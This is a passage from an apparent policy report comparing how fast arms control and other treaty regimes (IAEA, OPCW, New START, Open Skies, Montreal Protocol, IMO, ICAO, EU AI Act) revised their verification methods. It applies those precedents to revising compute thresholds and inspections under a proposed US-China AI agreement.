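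One delegation later told the United Nations that the Board had taken note of the supplement. In September 2014, the General Conference adopted a resolution by consensus. According to the text Berdennikov quotes, each plan requires "close consultation and coordination" with the state, which must also agree to the practical arrangements for any field measures not already in place. For the immediate future, the staff would concentrate on updating existing plans. Berdennikov called the wording on consultation a serious improvement but still wanted a complete definition of the factors and stricter rules on outside information.

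The secretariat therefore kept its method but used it in fewer countries than it had intended. Nine years after announcing that the method would extend to all states with comprehensive agreements, it was using individual plans for 53 states. All of them already had the broader conclusion, so they were the states the IAEA had the least reason to suspect.

### Revision times for techniques and access

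The table compares sampling at places inspectors could already enter with the wider access in the Additional Protocol.

| | Environmental sampling | Additional Protocol access |
|---|---|---|
| Problem recognised | July 1991 | July 1991 |
| Trials | From September 1993 | 27 visits by February 1995 |
| Board decision | June 1995 | May 1997 |
| Legally usable | June 1995, in the secretariat's view | When each state's protocol enters into force |
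| First use outside trials | Early 1996 | By 1999 |
| Time from recognition to first use | About 4.5 years | Between 6 and 8.5 years |

In the two states whose protocols entered into force in 2014, the IAEA gained the new access about 23 years after the discoveries in Iraq. It will not gain that access in states that never accept a protocol.

The Board caused little of the delay in sampling. About 26 months passed before the first trial, the trials and legal work took another 21 months, and inspectors began routine sampling about seven months after the Board's decision. The secretariat finished its technical and legal case in February 1995, so a director general with emergency powers would have saved about four months by acting then. A more independent secretariat might have begun trials sooner, but it would still have needed countries willing to host them.

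Even 4.5 years would be slow for AI. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would drop about 140-fold in that time. An inspectorate that took 4.5 years to replace its power readings would by then have to look for far smaller violations. A limit on link speed would lose much of its value within 28 months.

The secretariat described the State-Level Concept as a new way of using existing rights, so it should have been as easy to adopt as a new technique. But the first plan for an individual state came into use in 2001, ten years after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and in 2014 most states still had none. A reform within the secretariat's own authority can also be slow if it gives the staff more say over which countries to inspect most closely.

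### Whether consent explains the difference

Sampling gives the clearest evidence that the need for states' consent caused delay. The secretariat planned to take 1,000 samples a year by 1998, half at places inspectors could already enter and half at places that needed new authority. Inspectors could begin the first half in 1996, but the second half had to wait for each state's protocol. Neither money nor laboratory capacity explains the difference, because the two halves would use the same laboratories and cost about the same. The secretariat estimated the cost at about $5.2 million a year for the whole programme and $2.6 million for the second half.

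Money and laboratories did affect how soon large-scale sampling began. The 1996 budget set aside $1 million, half to run a new clean laboratory near Vienna and half for analysis. The secretariat had estimated an average cost of about $3,460 a sample, so the analysis money would have paid for only about 145 samples. The secretariat had expected the laboratory to start work soon after October 1995, but in August 1996 full operation was still a month away. If there had been more money and the laboratory had opened earlier, sampling would have spread faster, and the gap between techniques and access would have been wider.

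The lack of a crisis cannot explain the gap either, because both reforms responded to Iraq. But crises probably affect how quickly states act. The negotiators of the 1971 model had considered undeclared material, yet inspectors did little about it until Iraq. By March 1995 the pressure had eased enough for Blix to tell the Board that the IAEA had managed reasonably well without the measures in Part 2 and "could wait a little longer". States that feared an imminent disaster might move much faster than they did in the 1990s, so the IAEA's record does not set a minimum time for strengthening an AI agreement.

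The State-Level Concept is weaker evidence for the same point. The secretariat wanted to save effort and could not point to a recent failure like Iraq. States spent two years questioning the change, although it did not formally require their consent. However, Rockwood mentions reports that outside politics made the dispute worse, so the absence of a crisis may not have been the main reason for it.

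Part 2 was also larger and more complicated than sampling alone. Some of the two years between the Board's decisions went into defining what states must declare and how they could protect commercial secrets, and a secretariat acting alone would have had to do some of that work too. Drafting cannot explain any delay after the Board approved the text in May 1997. Some governments then had to change their laws before they could accept the protocol, and others chose not to accept it.

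## How quickly other arms control regimes changed their methods

Some treaty bodies have agreed on changes within weeks, much faster than the IAEA did after its failure in Iraq. The quickest changes were either small adjustments that both sides wanted or decisions that some states imposed on others that objected. Changes that required new inspection equipment could take years, even when everyone accepted them in principle.

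### Adding a nerve agent to a list

On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed the chemical's identity in April. The chemical was not on the convention's *schedules*, the lists of chemicals subject to verification.

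The schedules are in an annex, so member states can change them through the convention's 90-day procedure. This is a form of *tacit acceptance*, in which silence counts as consent. A member sends a proposal to the director general, who circulates and evaluates it before the council makes its recommendation. If any member objects within the 90 days, the conference of all member states decides. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the director general announces it.

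The United States, Canada and the Netherlands used this procedure to add two families of Novichok-type agents. The dates below come from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in Salisbury | 4 March 2018 | – |
| OPCW confirms the chemical | 12 April 2018 | 39 |
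| Three states propose the change | 16 October 2018 | 187 |
| Director general's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
| Council recommends adoption | 14 January 2019 | 31 |
| Conference adopts it, after an objection | 27 November 2019 | 317 |
| Director general notifies members | 10 December 2019 | 13 |
| Change takes effect | 7 June 2020 | 180 |

The whole process took 27 months. Russia objected at first but changed its position once other states accepted its own proposal to list further chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that Russia submitted its proposal in November 2018, consulted the three other governments the following summer, and sent in a modified text in September. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on the same day, as TribLive's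 *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* reports.

If nobody had objected, the Novichok change could have taken effect in October 2019, about seven and a half months earlier than it did. The delay between the attack and the proposal was almost exactly as long. Only states can propose changes to the schedules. If the OPCW's director general could also propose them, doing so as soon as the OPCW had confirmed the chemical could have saved up to six months.

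Some governments may also have needed longer to apply the change. The OPCW gives 7 June 2020 as the date for all members, but the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 for Canada, which had helped to propose the change.

At this pace, an AI treaty would struggle to keep a compute threshold current. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a tenfold margin would last about two years. Even without an objection, a new threshold would take about one of those years to go from proposal to entry into force.

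The delay did less harm to the chemical regime because the schedules only determine which chemicals need verification. They do not define chemical weapons, and the convention already banned the use of a Novichok as a weapon. An AI treaty could work the same way, with a ceiling that applies to training on any hardware and a list of AI chips that only determines what inspectors monitor. A new kind of chip might then go unmonitored for two years, but a developer who used it for a training run above the ceiling would still be breaking the treaty.

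These were also the first chemicals members had added to the schedules since the convention took effect in 1997, according to Chemistry World. One round of changes in 22 years is little evidence of how well the procedure would work if revisions were frequent. The three governments' proposal took 600 days to become binding. If a treaty had to list a new kind of AI chip every year and each change took that long, governments would be negotiating the next change before the last one took effect.

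### Giving the OPCW power to assign blame

Until late 2017, a joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations investigated who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. After it lapsed, Russian vetoes blocked several Security Council attempts to restart independent investigations, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. The OPCW could still establish that an attack had happened, but nobody was identifying the attackers. The OPCW's director general called this a "major gap".

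Eleven governments requested a special session of the OPCW's conference on 30 May 2018. Britain submitted a revised draft decision on 22 June, and the conference adopted it on 27 June, 28 days after the request. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that members voted down five amendments, from Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi, before passing the decision by 82 votes to 24.

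The OPCW decision needed a two-thirds majority, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* (2018) notes. Twenty-six states abstained, and the decision would have failed if abstentions had counted as votes. Only 42 per cent of the OPCW's 193 members voted for it.

In its 2018 decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, the OPCW told its secretariat to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The decision also let the director general provide experts to any other member that asked for help investigating an attack on its own territory. It gave inspectors no new right to enter a country. The decision mainly changed which conclusions the staff could publish, so it does not fit neatly into the categories of parameters, techniques and access rights.

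Opponents disputed whether the conference could do this by a vote. According to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, Russia argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states and that assigning blame is part of that power. Iran argued that the convention gives the secretariat no such role. At a review conference that November, opponents said the change required a formal amendment.

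Supporters relied on a clause that lets the conference decide on any matter within the convention's scope. The clause is broad enough to make their case plausible. But a majority could use the same clause to add other tasks that some members never accepted, and a government considering an AI treaty would probably notice that.

The secretariat then needed almost a year to start using its new power. The OPCW's *Initial Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2018), written a month after the vote, describes staff still assessing what people, money and technology they would need. The investigators began work in June 2019 and published their first report in April 2020, according to the OPCW (2020). The revision took about a year and a half from the end of the joint body, and a faster vote would hardly have shortened it.

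Opponents also contested the funding. In October 2018 the council failed to approve a budget that included the new work, although 27 members voted for it and five against. The conference passed the budget a month later by 99 votes to 27, after voting down three amendments from Iran and Russia. It also rejected a proposal from China and Russia for a working group to review how the secretariat would carry out the decision.

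The dispute spread to other business. The decision came "at a political cost", according to CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings. The review conference ended without an agreed final report, mainly because states disagreed over attribution. CBW Events also reports that the annual UN resolution on the convention, which usually passes by consensus, went to a vote, and seven states opposed it. When the investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe Syria had used chemical weapons, the council again had to vote on its response, according to HSToday. A statement circulated by the United Nations (2020) still accused Western countries of imposing the team on the OPCW in breach of the principle of consensus.

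However, the objectors did not leave. The OPCW had 193 members in both December 2018 and November 2019, and Russia joined the consensus on the Novichok listing seventeen months after the vote. This is limited evidence against the prediction that states will abandon a treaty if a majority changes it against their will. The vote imposed few new burdens on Russia, whereas a vote to re-run the work of Chinese data centres would impose a heavy one on China.

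In an AI treaty with many members, a majority could quickly authorise the staff to take steps that don't require an objecting state's help, such as publicly naming a violator. The staff would still need that state's cooperation to see its records. In a treaty between only the United States and China, neither could outvote the other.

### Technical changes under New START

Under New START, the United States and Russia made changes through the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which met at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. The commission could change the treaty's protocol and annexes, which contained the detailed inspection rules, according to the US State Department fact sheet *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010). A change that affected "substantive rights or obligations" would be a treaty amendment and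 would need the Senate's consent.

The two countries published eight agreements between February 2012 and October 2017, starting with the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012). Each took effect on the day they signed it. Several dealt with *telemetry*, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, and specified how much of it each side had to hand over and what equipment the other could use to play it back. Others made only administrative changes, such as setting new dates for exchanging data in 2018.

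An agreement of September 2012 contains the fastest procedure for replacing equipment. It let inspectors bring devices that would show whether anyone had tampered with the seals on their containers of radiation detectors. The devices had to be commercially available to both countries. The host had 30 days to accept a proposed device or refuse it with reasons, and inspectors could switch to another make or model in the same way. Little was at stake, because the devices had to stay at the point of entry and never went to a missile base. Still, two rivals agreed once on a procedure and then used it for later changes of equipment.

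The agreement of April 2017 revised the list of American neutron detectors, which inspectors used to check for nuclear material. It also required inspectors to remove from the country any detector that could measure another kind of radiation. Russia could therefore accept new equipment with less worry about what else it might reveal. Inspectors who replaced a power meter in a data centre might have to accept a similar limit on what the new meter could record.

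The signing dates show only how quickly an agreed change became legally usable. The commission's discussions were confidential unless both sides decided otherwise, so the time from recognising a problem to signing is generally unknown. It may sometimes have been long, since a 2014 agreement on measuring the covers of American Trident missiles used the results of a 2005 demonstration held under an earlier treaty.

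The legal limit would also be harder to apply to AI. Replacing one power meter with another looks like a technical change, but requiring snapshots of models in training would probably create a new substantive right, which in the United States would have to go to the Senate. A commission like New START's could therefore keep existing techniques working but could not give inspectors much more access.

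### From film to digital cameras

The Open Skies Treaty took effect in 2002 and let its 34 members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to photograph military forces and industrial sites. According to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010), the aircraft in 2005 still carried black-and-white film cameras based on 1960s technology. The working group in charge of sensors had not functioned for more than seven years. Members revived it in 2005, when three of their technical decisions were about to expire.

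By 2007 the group could see that digital cameras were replacing film. In 2008 it invited seven manufacturers to present their products, and American test flights supplied every member with sample images. Members practised analysing digital images together in 2009 and adopted rules for digital cameras in May 2010, about three years after recognising the need.

Most governments then had no definite plans to buy the cameras. Simmons (2010), who chaired the working group, explained in *Transition to the Digital Future* that cost was the main obstacle, because governments also had to fit each camera into an aircraft and pay for computers, software and maintenance. Kodak had already announced that it would stop making two of the three types of film it supplied for the flights. Simmons suggested that members share equipment and think about their plans for 2015 or even 2020.

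Each camera also needed approval from other governments. Brookings' *The case for open skies* describes how the owner had to circulate technical data, demonstrate how it processed the images, and let foreign experts examine the aircraft. The treaty allowed 120 days for certification, according to SC Magazine. In June 2014, TASS's *US certifies Russia's new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights* reported that all 34 members had certified a digital camera on Russia's An-30B aircraft, seven years after the working group recognised the problem.

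The new cameras caused disputes even though the Open Skies Treaty already allowed them. When Russia sought approval in February 2016 for digital cameras on another aircraft, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency warned that they would give Russia a significant advantage. Other American officials thought the treaty covered the cameras and said they added no new capability. In September 2018 the United States was the only one of 23 countries present that refused to certify a further Russian aircraft, and it reversed its decision within days. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* notes that members had approved the same camera on two other aircraft in 2016.

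The United States had planned to finish its own switch to digital cameras by late 2019, but in 2020 The War Zone's *Air Force Is Down To One Tired Old Jet* reported that an American aircraft was still testing them. Other members would then have to certify the cameras. The United States left the treaty that year, and in January 2021 Russia announced that it would also begin to withdraw, according to the European Leadership Network's *Open Skies in the Arctic* (2021). Thirteen years after members recognised the problem, the United States, one of the two states that mattered most, had still not completed the change.

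Agreeing on the rules took less than half of the seven years before Russia's first certification. A secretariat that could write the rules itself might have saved some of that time, but it could not have paid for cameras or fitted them to aircraft. Governments could also postpone the expense because film still worked. An AI inspectorate might get money sooner if its only working method had failed.

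### Inspections that Iraq could not legally refuse

The UN Security Council created new access rights in Iraq far faster than the IAEA could obtain them from other countries. After the Gulf War, Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 made inspections part of the ceasefire terms. It created a Special Commission to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and gave the nuclear inspections to the IAEA. Inspectors began work in May, about six weeks later, and could visit sites that Iraq had not declared.

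Iraqi officials blocked some inspections in June. On 15 August, less than two months later, Resolution 707 demanded unrestricted access to any site and allowed inspectors to fly over the whole country. No treaty body has a comparable power to add access rights over the host's objection.

Long-term monitoring went more slowly because it depended on Iraqi cooperation. The Security Council approved monitoring plans in October 1991, but Iraq did not accept them until November 1993. Inspectors can search a building once against the host's wishes, but cameras need electricity and repairs and are of little use if the host tampers with them. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's obstruction to fear of overthrow, which may also explain why legal compulsion achieved so little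 over time.

The Security Council could impose these terms because Iraq had just lost a war and was under economic sanctions. Neither condition applies to the United States or China, and each country can veto a resolution against itself. The precedent is more relevant to a third country suspected of hosting a secret training run. If both powers wanted to stop the run, they could try to get the Security Council to order inspections within weeks, though any other permanent member could veto them.

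### What the Alva Myrdal Centre's database can show

These cases are few, and some are included because their records are unusually good. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, makes a broader comparison, covering 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It uses a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden.

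One study found that treaties between two countries relied on the countries' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while treaties with more members used inspectors from an international body 47 per cent of the time. These bodies used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did. A US-China agreement with its own secretariat would therefore be unusual, and a joint commission like New START's has more precedents.

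Wan, Miars and colleagues used the same database to score 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification is, in *Trust but Quantify*. The score depends on factors such as how much inspectors may see and whether inspections start automatically. New START scored 57 and Open Skies 36. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and their online tool lets users change them. A high score does not mean that a treaty will last, since the two governments failed to renew New START.

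Both analyses came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and examine how negotiators designed verification. Neither measures how long later revisions took, so the database does not show whether AI would need faster revision than any past regime achieved. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect a mismatch in pace, though this is their judgement rather than a result from the data. They estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the chemical convention's 1997 procedures largely still work because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed. The chemical example also suggests that some regimes changed slowly because they had little need to change, so their records may understate how fast states could act.

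If AI verification methods lasted 24 months, a revision that took as long as giving the OPCW its attribution power would arrive in time, but one that took as long as listing the Novichok agents would be three months late. If methods lasted only six months, a revision as quick as imposing inspections on Iraq would still arrive in time, and so might one as quick as some of New START's small adjustments. A revision that took as long as the switch to digital cameras would be too late in either case.

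### The precedents compared

| Case | Kind of revision | Revision time | Form of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok listing, 2018–2020 | Parameter: list of chemicals | 27 months from the attack | Tacit acceptance failed after an objection; consensus of member states |
| OPCW attribution power, 2018–2019 | New task, with no new access | 28 days from request to vote; about 18 months from the gap to first use | Two-thirds of votes cast, over objections from Russia and others |
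| New START commission, 2012–2017 | Techniques and minor parameters | Legally usable on signing; earlier delay mostly unknown | Both governments, without new ratification |
| New START seal-checking devices | Technique: replacement equipment | Host must answer within 30 days | Host, under a procedure agreed in advance |
| Open Skies digital cameras, from 2007 | Technique | 7 years for Russia's first certification; American switch unfinished after 13 | Agreed rules, then certification of each aircraft and camera |
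| UN inspections in Iraq, from 1991 | Access rights | About 6 weeks to first inspection; over 2 years for Iraq to accept long-term monitoring | Security Council order after a military defeat |

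## Whether rapid revision can be combined with state consent

In the arms control cases, states changed rules quickly either when both sides wanted the change or when some states overruled others. Treaties on pollution, shipping and aviation take a middle course, in which governments agree in advance to a procedure for changes they have not yet seen. These procedures differ mainly in whether a state that objects is bound anyway or can opt out. An opt-out does little harm if the state that uses it mostly hurts itself. In the US-China example, however, it could defeat the whole agreement, because a state with something to hide is the most likely to opt out of a new check.

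### Adjustments that bind every party

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* phases out chemicals such as CFCs, which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its parties can tighten the limit on a listed chemical without ratifying anything:

1. The parties assess whether the existing limits are adequate.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed "adjustment" to every party at least six months before the meeting that will vote on it.
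3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting.
4. Six months after the formal notice goes out, the change normally binds every party, including those that voted against it.

According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the parties adopted their first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, and these took effect a little over eight months later, on 7 March 1991. Adjustments adopted in Vienna in December 1995 took effect eight months later, and two of those months passed before the notice went out, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Including the six months' warning before a vote, a change takes about 14 months from proposal to legal force.

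The procedure has produced large changes. The original text would only have halved the use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. After adjustments in 1990 and 1992, developed countries had to stop using them by 1996, apart from uses the parties agreed were essential. The UN Environment Programme's list, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, shows adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, five of them in the first decade.

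However, an adjustment can only change the numbers for chemicals already on the list. To add a chemical, the parties have to amend the protocol, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. In 2016 they agreed in Kigali to add HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. China accepted that amendment in 2021 and the United States in 2022. An AI treaty could likewise let states adjust a compute ceiling by vote, while new kinds of inspection would bind only the states that ratify them.

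The voting rule would be harder to copy. Originally, a two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals. The parties later replaced this requirement with the two separate majorities, according to an amendment text published by UNEP. If an AI treaty weighted votes by computing capacity and the United States had more than half of it, it could block a change alone, but China could not. If each country counted as its own group, both would have to agree, as on MIRI's council. The Montreal rule avoids vetoes because each group has many members, so none can block a change alone.

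The protocol has survived cheating, but it had a means of detection that an AI treaty would lack. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. A study the next year traced much of the increase to eastern China. Scientists could detect the rise by sampling the air, without entering a factory, and it still took them about six years. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so even if a majority could bind a cheating government to a lower compute ceiling, inspectors would still have to find another way to detect the violation.

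Parties to the protocol also restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which makes leaving expensive. Both treaty drafts would similarly deny AI chips to most buyers in non-member states. That threat would deter countries that import their chips from leaving. It would deter the United States much less, and its effect on China would weaken as Chinese chipmaking improved.

### Silence as consent in shipping

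The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted tacit acceptance because its earlier amendment procedure had failed. Under the 1960 version of its main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, two-thirds of the parties had to accept an amendment before it took effect. Governments were so slow to respond that none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever took effect.

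The 1974 version reversed the default for most technical rules. Once two-thirds of the parties voting have adopted an amendment, it counts as accepted on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of all parties or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. That date is normally two years after adoption, but governments can shorten the wait to one year. The amendment takes effect six months after acceptance, so the fastest possible change takes 18 months. Governments came close to this minimum after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and the rules took effect on 1 July 2004.

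A state that objects in time does not have to apply the amendment. This is tolerable in shipping because ships trade by entering other countries' ports, where governments can inspect them and set conditions for entry. A data centre stays in one country, so if China objected to the re-running of recorded work, American officials could not later inspect the chips as they could inspect a ship that entered a US port.

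With only two parties, a single objection also stops an amendment for both, since one state is more than a third of the membership. Tacit acceptance then gives each state a veto that it must use by a deadline. This would still be an improvement on ratification, because a government that disliked a change would have to object openly by a fixed date instead of leaving the text unratified for years, and the other government would learn of the dispute early. The September draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses tacit acceptance for amendments its council recommends, with a 90-day deadline.

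### Declared differences in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gives states more freedom. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, its council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states disapprove within a set period of at least three months. A state that finds a new standard impracticable can keep its own rule if it tells ICAO how the rule differs. When the council changes an existing standard, the state must give this notice within 60 days.

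Even a widely supported change can take years to reach aircraft. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014. Twenty months later, in November 2015, ICAO's council adopted a standard for airlines to track aircraft over the oceans every 15 minutes. The standard applied from November 2018, which gave airlines another three years to prepare.

Declared differences are useful in aviation because pilots and airlines can plan around a rule they know about, and nobody gains much by hiding one. In an AI agreement, they would suit matters such as the format of workload records. If China logged chip-hours differently from the United States, inspectors could convert the figures. A declared refusal to let inspectors re-run recorded workloads would be riskier, because officials in a cheating government would know where to put the secret work. The United States would at least know which check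 was missing and could decide whether the remaining ones were enough.

### The European Commission's power over a compute threshold

The European Commission is the closest existing parallel to a director general who can change a FLOP threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act says its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP should change with technology and authorises the Commission to amend it. The Commission does this through a *delegated act*, to which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, have three months to object. Either can extend that period by three months. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law.

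Member governments gave their consent when they passed the Act. Afterwards they can stop a change only if enough of them vote together, so France or Germany cannot veto a new threshold alone. They can also take away the Commission's power to make these changes. The timetable of three to six months begins only once the Commission has prepared and adopted a change, so it does not limit how long the preparation takes. Ansari complained that the European threshold stayed fixed while training runs grew, but officials already had the power to change it.

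The AI Act's threshold applies to companies, which the Commission can fine and which can challenge the Commission in court, so the procedure does not have to withstand cheating by a rival state. The United States and China have no common parliament to object on their behalf and no court whose judgment both would obey. They could copy the three-month objection period, but if either could object alone, each could still veto a revision within that period.

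### A threshold that falls by formula

States could avoid later votes by agreeing on the whole series of changes when they sign. Suppose the ceiling starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and falls by two-thirds each year, to 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. Both governments consent once, and each change takes effect on its scheduled date without a meeting.

The weakness of this ceiling is that nobody knows how fast it should fall. If the computation needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, the ceiling would become twice as lax every year, or 16 times as lax after four years, compared with 1,296 times for a fixed ceiling. If the computation needed only halved each year, the ceiling would be about five times stricter than intended after four years and would stop projects that nobody had meant to ban.

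Another option is to tie the ceiling to measured progress. Pistillo and colleagues describe proposals to define thresholds in "effective compute", such as 10²⁵ FLOP at 2023 efficiency, much as economists state prices in a particular year's money. But nobody has agreed on how to calculate it. Officials would have to choose a performance test, and developers could tune models to that test or avoid it. Both governments would also want to influence the figure, since it would determine what their companies could build. And an index of algorithmic progress would miss other reasons to change a threshold, such as better protection against misuse.

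A simple schedule therefore seems more practical, perhaps with a rule that the ceiling falls each year unless both governments agree to hold it. Either government could then veto a hold, but neither could block the reduction alone. A government that had found a way to train dangerous models with less computation could not keep the old ceiling by refusing to vote. But a government that sincerely thought the schedule too strict would need its rival's permission to slow it down, and might leave the agreement instead.

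### Changes that lapse and agreements that expire

Under the drafts, emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless states approve them. A government that benefits from the gap can therefore wait for a change to lapse, provided it has a veto or enough votes to block approval.

A treaty could also reverse this default. An emergency change that tightened a threshold might stay in force until the next annual review unless both governments rejected it, while any change that loosened one would need both governments' approval first. Staff mistakes would then last for months instead of weeks and cost more in lost business. But owners would have time to comply before the rule changed again.

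Defaults can matter a lot in routine work. Under the September draft, a planned training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP is approved if the agency does not answer the report within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. Under MIRI's version, a run cannot start until inspectors approve it in writing. If the agency had too few staff, the September rule might let a dangerous run through, while MIRI's would delay many harmless ones.

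Agreements that expire put the whole arrangement up for renewal, with the risks described earlier of bargaining over tariffs and of inspectors losing their jobs. MIRI's agreement instead has no end date, and the parties review it every three years, though MIRI thinks the interval may need to be shorter. Miotti would hold a review at least once a year. Fixed review dates seem to help. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey which found that American federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so.

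Rapid revision could be combined with state consent by making the ban and the inspectors' access permanent and letting only the numerical ceilings expire. If the United States and China had not agreed on a new ceiling by 31 December, the next one on a preset schedule would apply. Neither government could then use the deadline to end inspections or extract a trade concession.

MIRI also mentions a much harsher form of renewal. Factories could build locks into new AI chips so that the chips stop working unless several governments keep approving them. If a state left the agreement, the others would withhold approval and its chips would shut down. A government that vetoed a necessary change would therefore risk losing the use of its own data centres. But Washington and Beijing could also shut down chips used by each other's ordinary businesses during an unrelated dispute. Like any other on-chip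 mechanism, the locks would take years to reach most chips, and they would not affect older chips that someone had hidden.

### Access agreed at the outset

Under MIRI's draft, states consent in advance to future techniques at declared sites. They accept continuous verification of how chips are used, by methods that the staff choose and update. The draft's list of methods, which includes cameras, power measurements and re-running, is explicitly incomplete. A new sensor would therefore need no new access right, although the American or Chinese government could still veto it.

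States with secret work might accept this more readily because the draft allows different treatment for different sites. A military data centre could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. MIRI admits that the agreement might suffer if states saw such differences as unfair. Russia also complained of unfair differences in treatment under the IAEA's State-Level Concept.

Both drafts use a quota for undeclared sites. A state must accept up to 20 inspections a year of places where someone credibly suspects a violation, and must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Governments would agree to a number of visits without knowing where, much as the United States and the Soviet Union tried to do for nuclear tests in 1963.

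A quota can also become outdated. Twenty visits might be enough as long as a violation needs a large building. But suppose a government spreads a run over 64 clusters, each small enough to be exempt, among 10,000 similar clusters doing lawful work. If inspectors chose clusters at random, 20 visits would give them a 12 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 64. They would need a larger quota or better intelligence. Under the September draft, a council majority could raise the quota, but in MIRI's version the government hiding the clusters could refuse the increase.

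### Restricting research so that methods last longer

Both drafts also propose that states ban research that would make inspectors' methods obsolete, since inspectors may not be able to replace those methods quickly. MIRI's list of such research covers training methods that would work outside monitored sites or need far less computation, new ways of making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Each of these could undermine a particular check. For example, more efficient chips use less electricity, so a hidden data centre is harder to find, and a new manufacturing method might create a supply of chips that nobody tracks.

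A division of the secretariat, with a representative from each state, would classify this research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled work, and the staff could review it. Nobody would be allowed to fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Inspectors would interview researchers, track who employs them and place auditors in some organisations.

Slowing algorithmic progress from sixfold to 1.5-fold a year could help a great deal. By the earlier arithmetic, a tenfold margin would then last more than five years, which is enough time for ordinary diplomacy.

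MIRI itself calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and the costs would be considerable:

- *Lost benefits.* Google's work on loosely linked training also makes large runs more reliable, and efficient chips save electricity in lawful data centres as well as secret ones. The September draft goes further than MIRI's and would restrict any improvement in the efficiency with which people develop or use AI.
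- *Surveillance.* MIRI estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and about a million work for the main hardware companies. MIRI accepts that a government could misuse a system for tracking researchers, though it thinks uncontrolled AI development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.
- *Legal conflict.* In 1979 the American government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy was constitutional, so a ban on publishing AI research would probably end up in court.

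The restrictions could even harm verification. Inspectors need to know how people might evade their methods, and much of what they know about low-communication training comes from published papers. The staff could study this kind of training as controlled research, but outside experts could no longer freely point out weaknesses in verification.

A rival that cheated would benefit both from continuing its own research and from honest countries stopping theirs. MIRI expects intelligence agencies to notice a large secret programme but concedes that a small one might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. The list of banned research would also need frequent revision, so both drafts let the director general change its limits in an emergency. Restricting research could make changes to the ceiling less frequent, but states would have to keep one more definition up to date.

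### How far a ceiling erodes while states decide

Suppose a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is exactly right on the day states set it, and the computation needed for a given capability then falls threefold or sixfold a year. The table shows how many times more lax the ceiling becomes during each procedure.

| Procedure | Time | Threefold yearly progress | Sixfold yearly progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change awaiting approval | 30 days | 1.1 | 1.2 |
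| EU delegated act, longest objection period | 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Annual review | 1 year | 3 | 6 |
| Montreal adjustment, from proposal to force | About 14 months | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| IMO security rules, from adoption to force | About 18.5 months | 5.4 | 16 |
| MIRI's review conference | 3 years | 27 | 216 |
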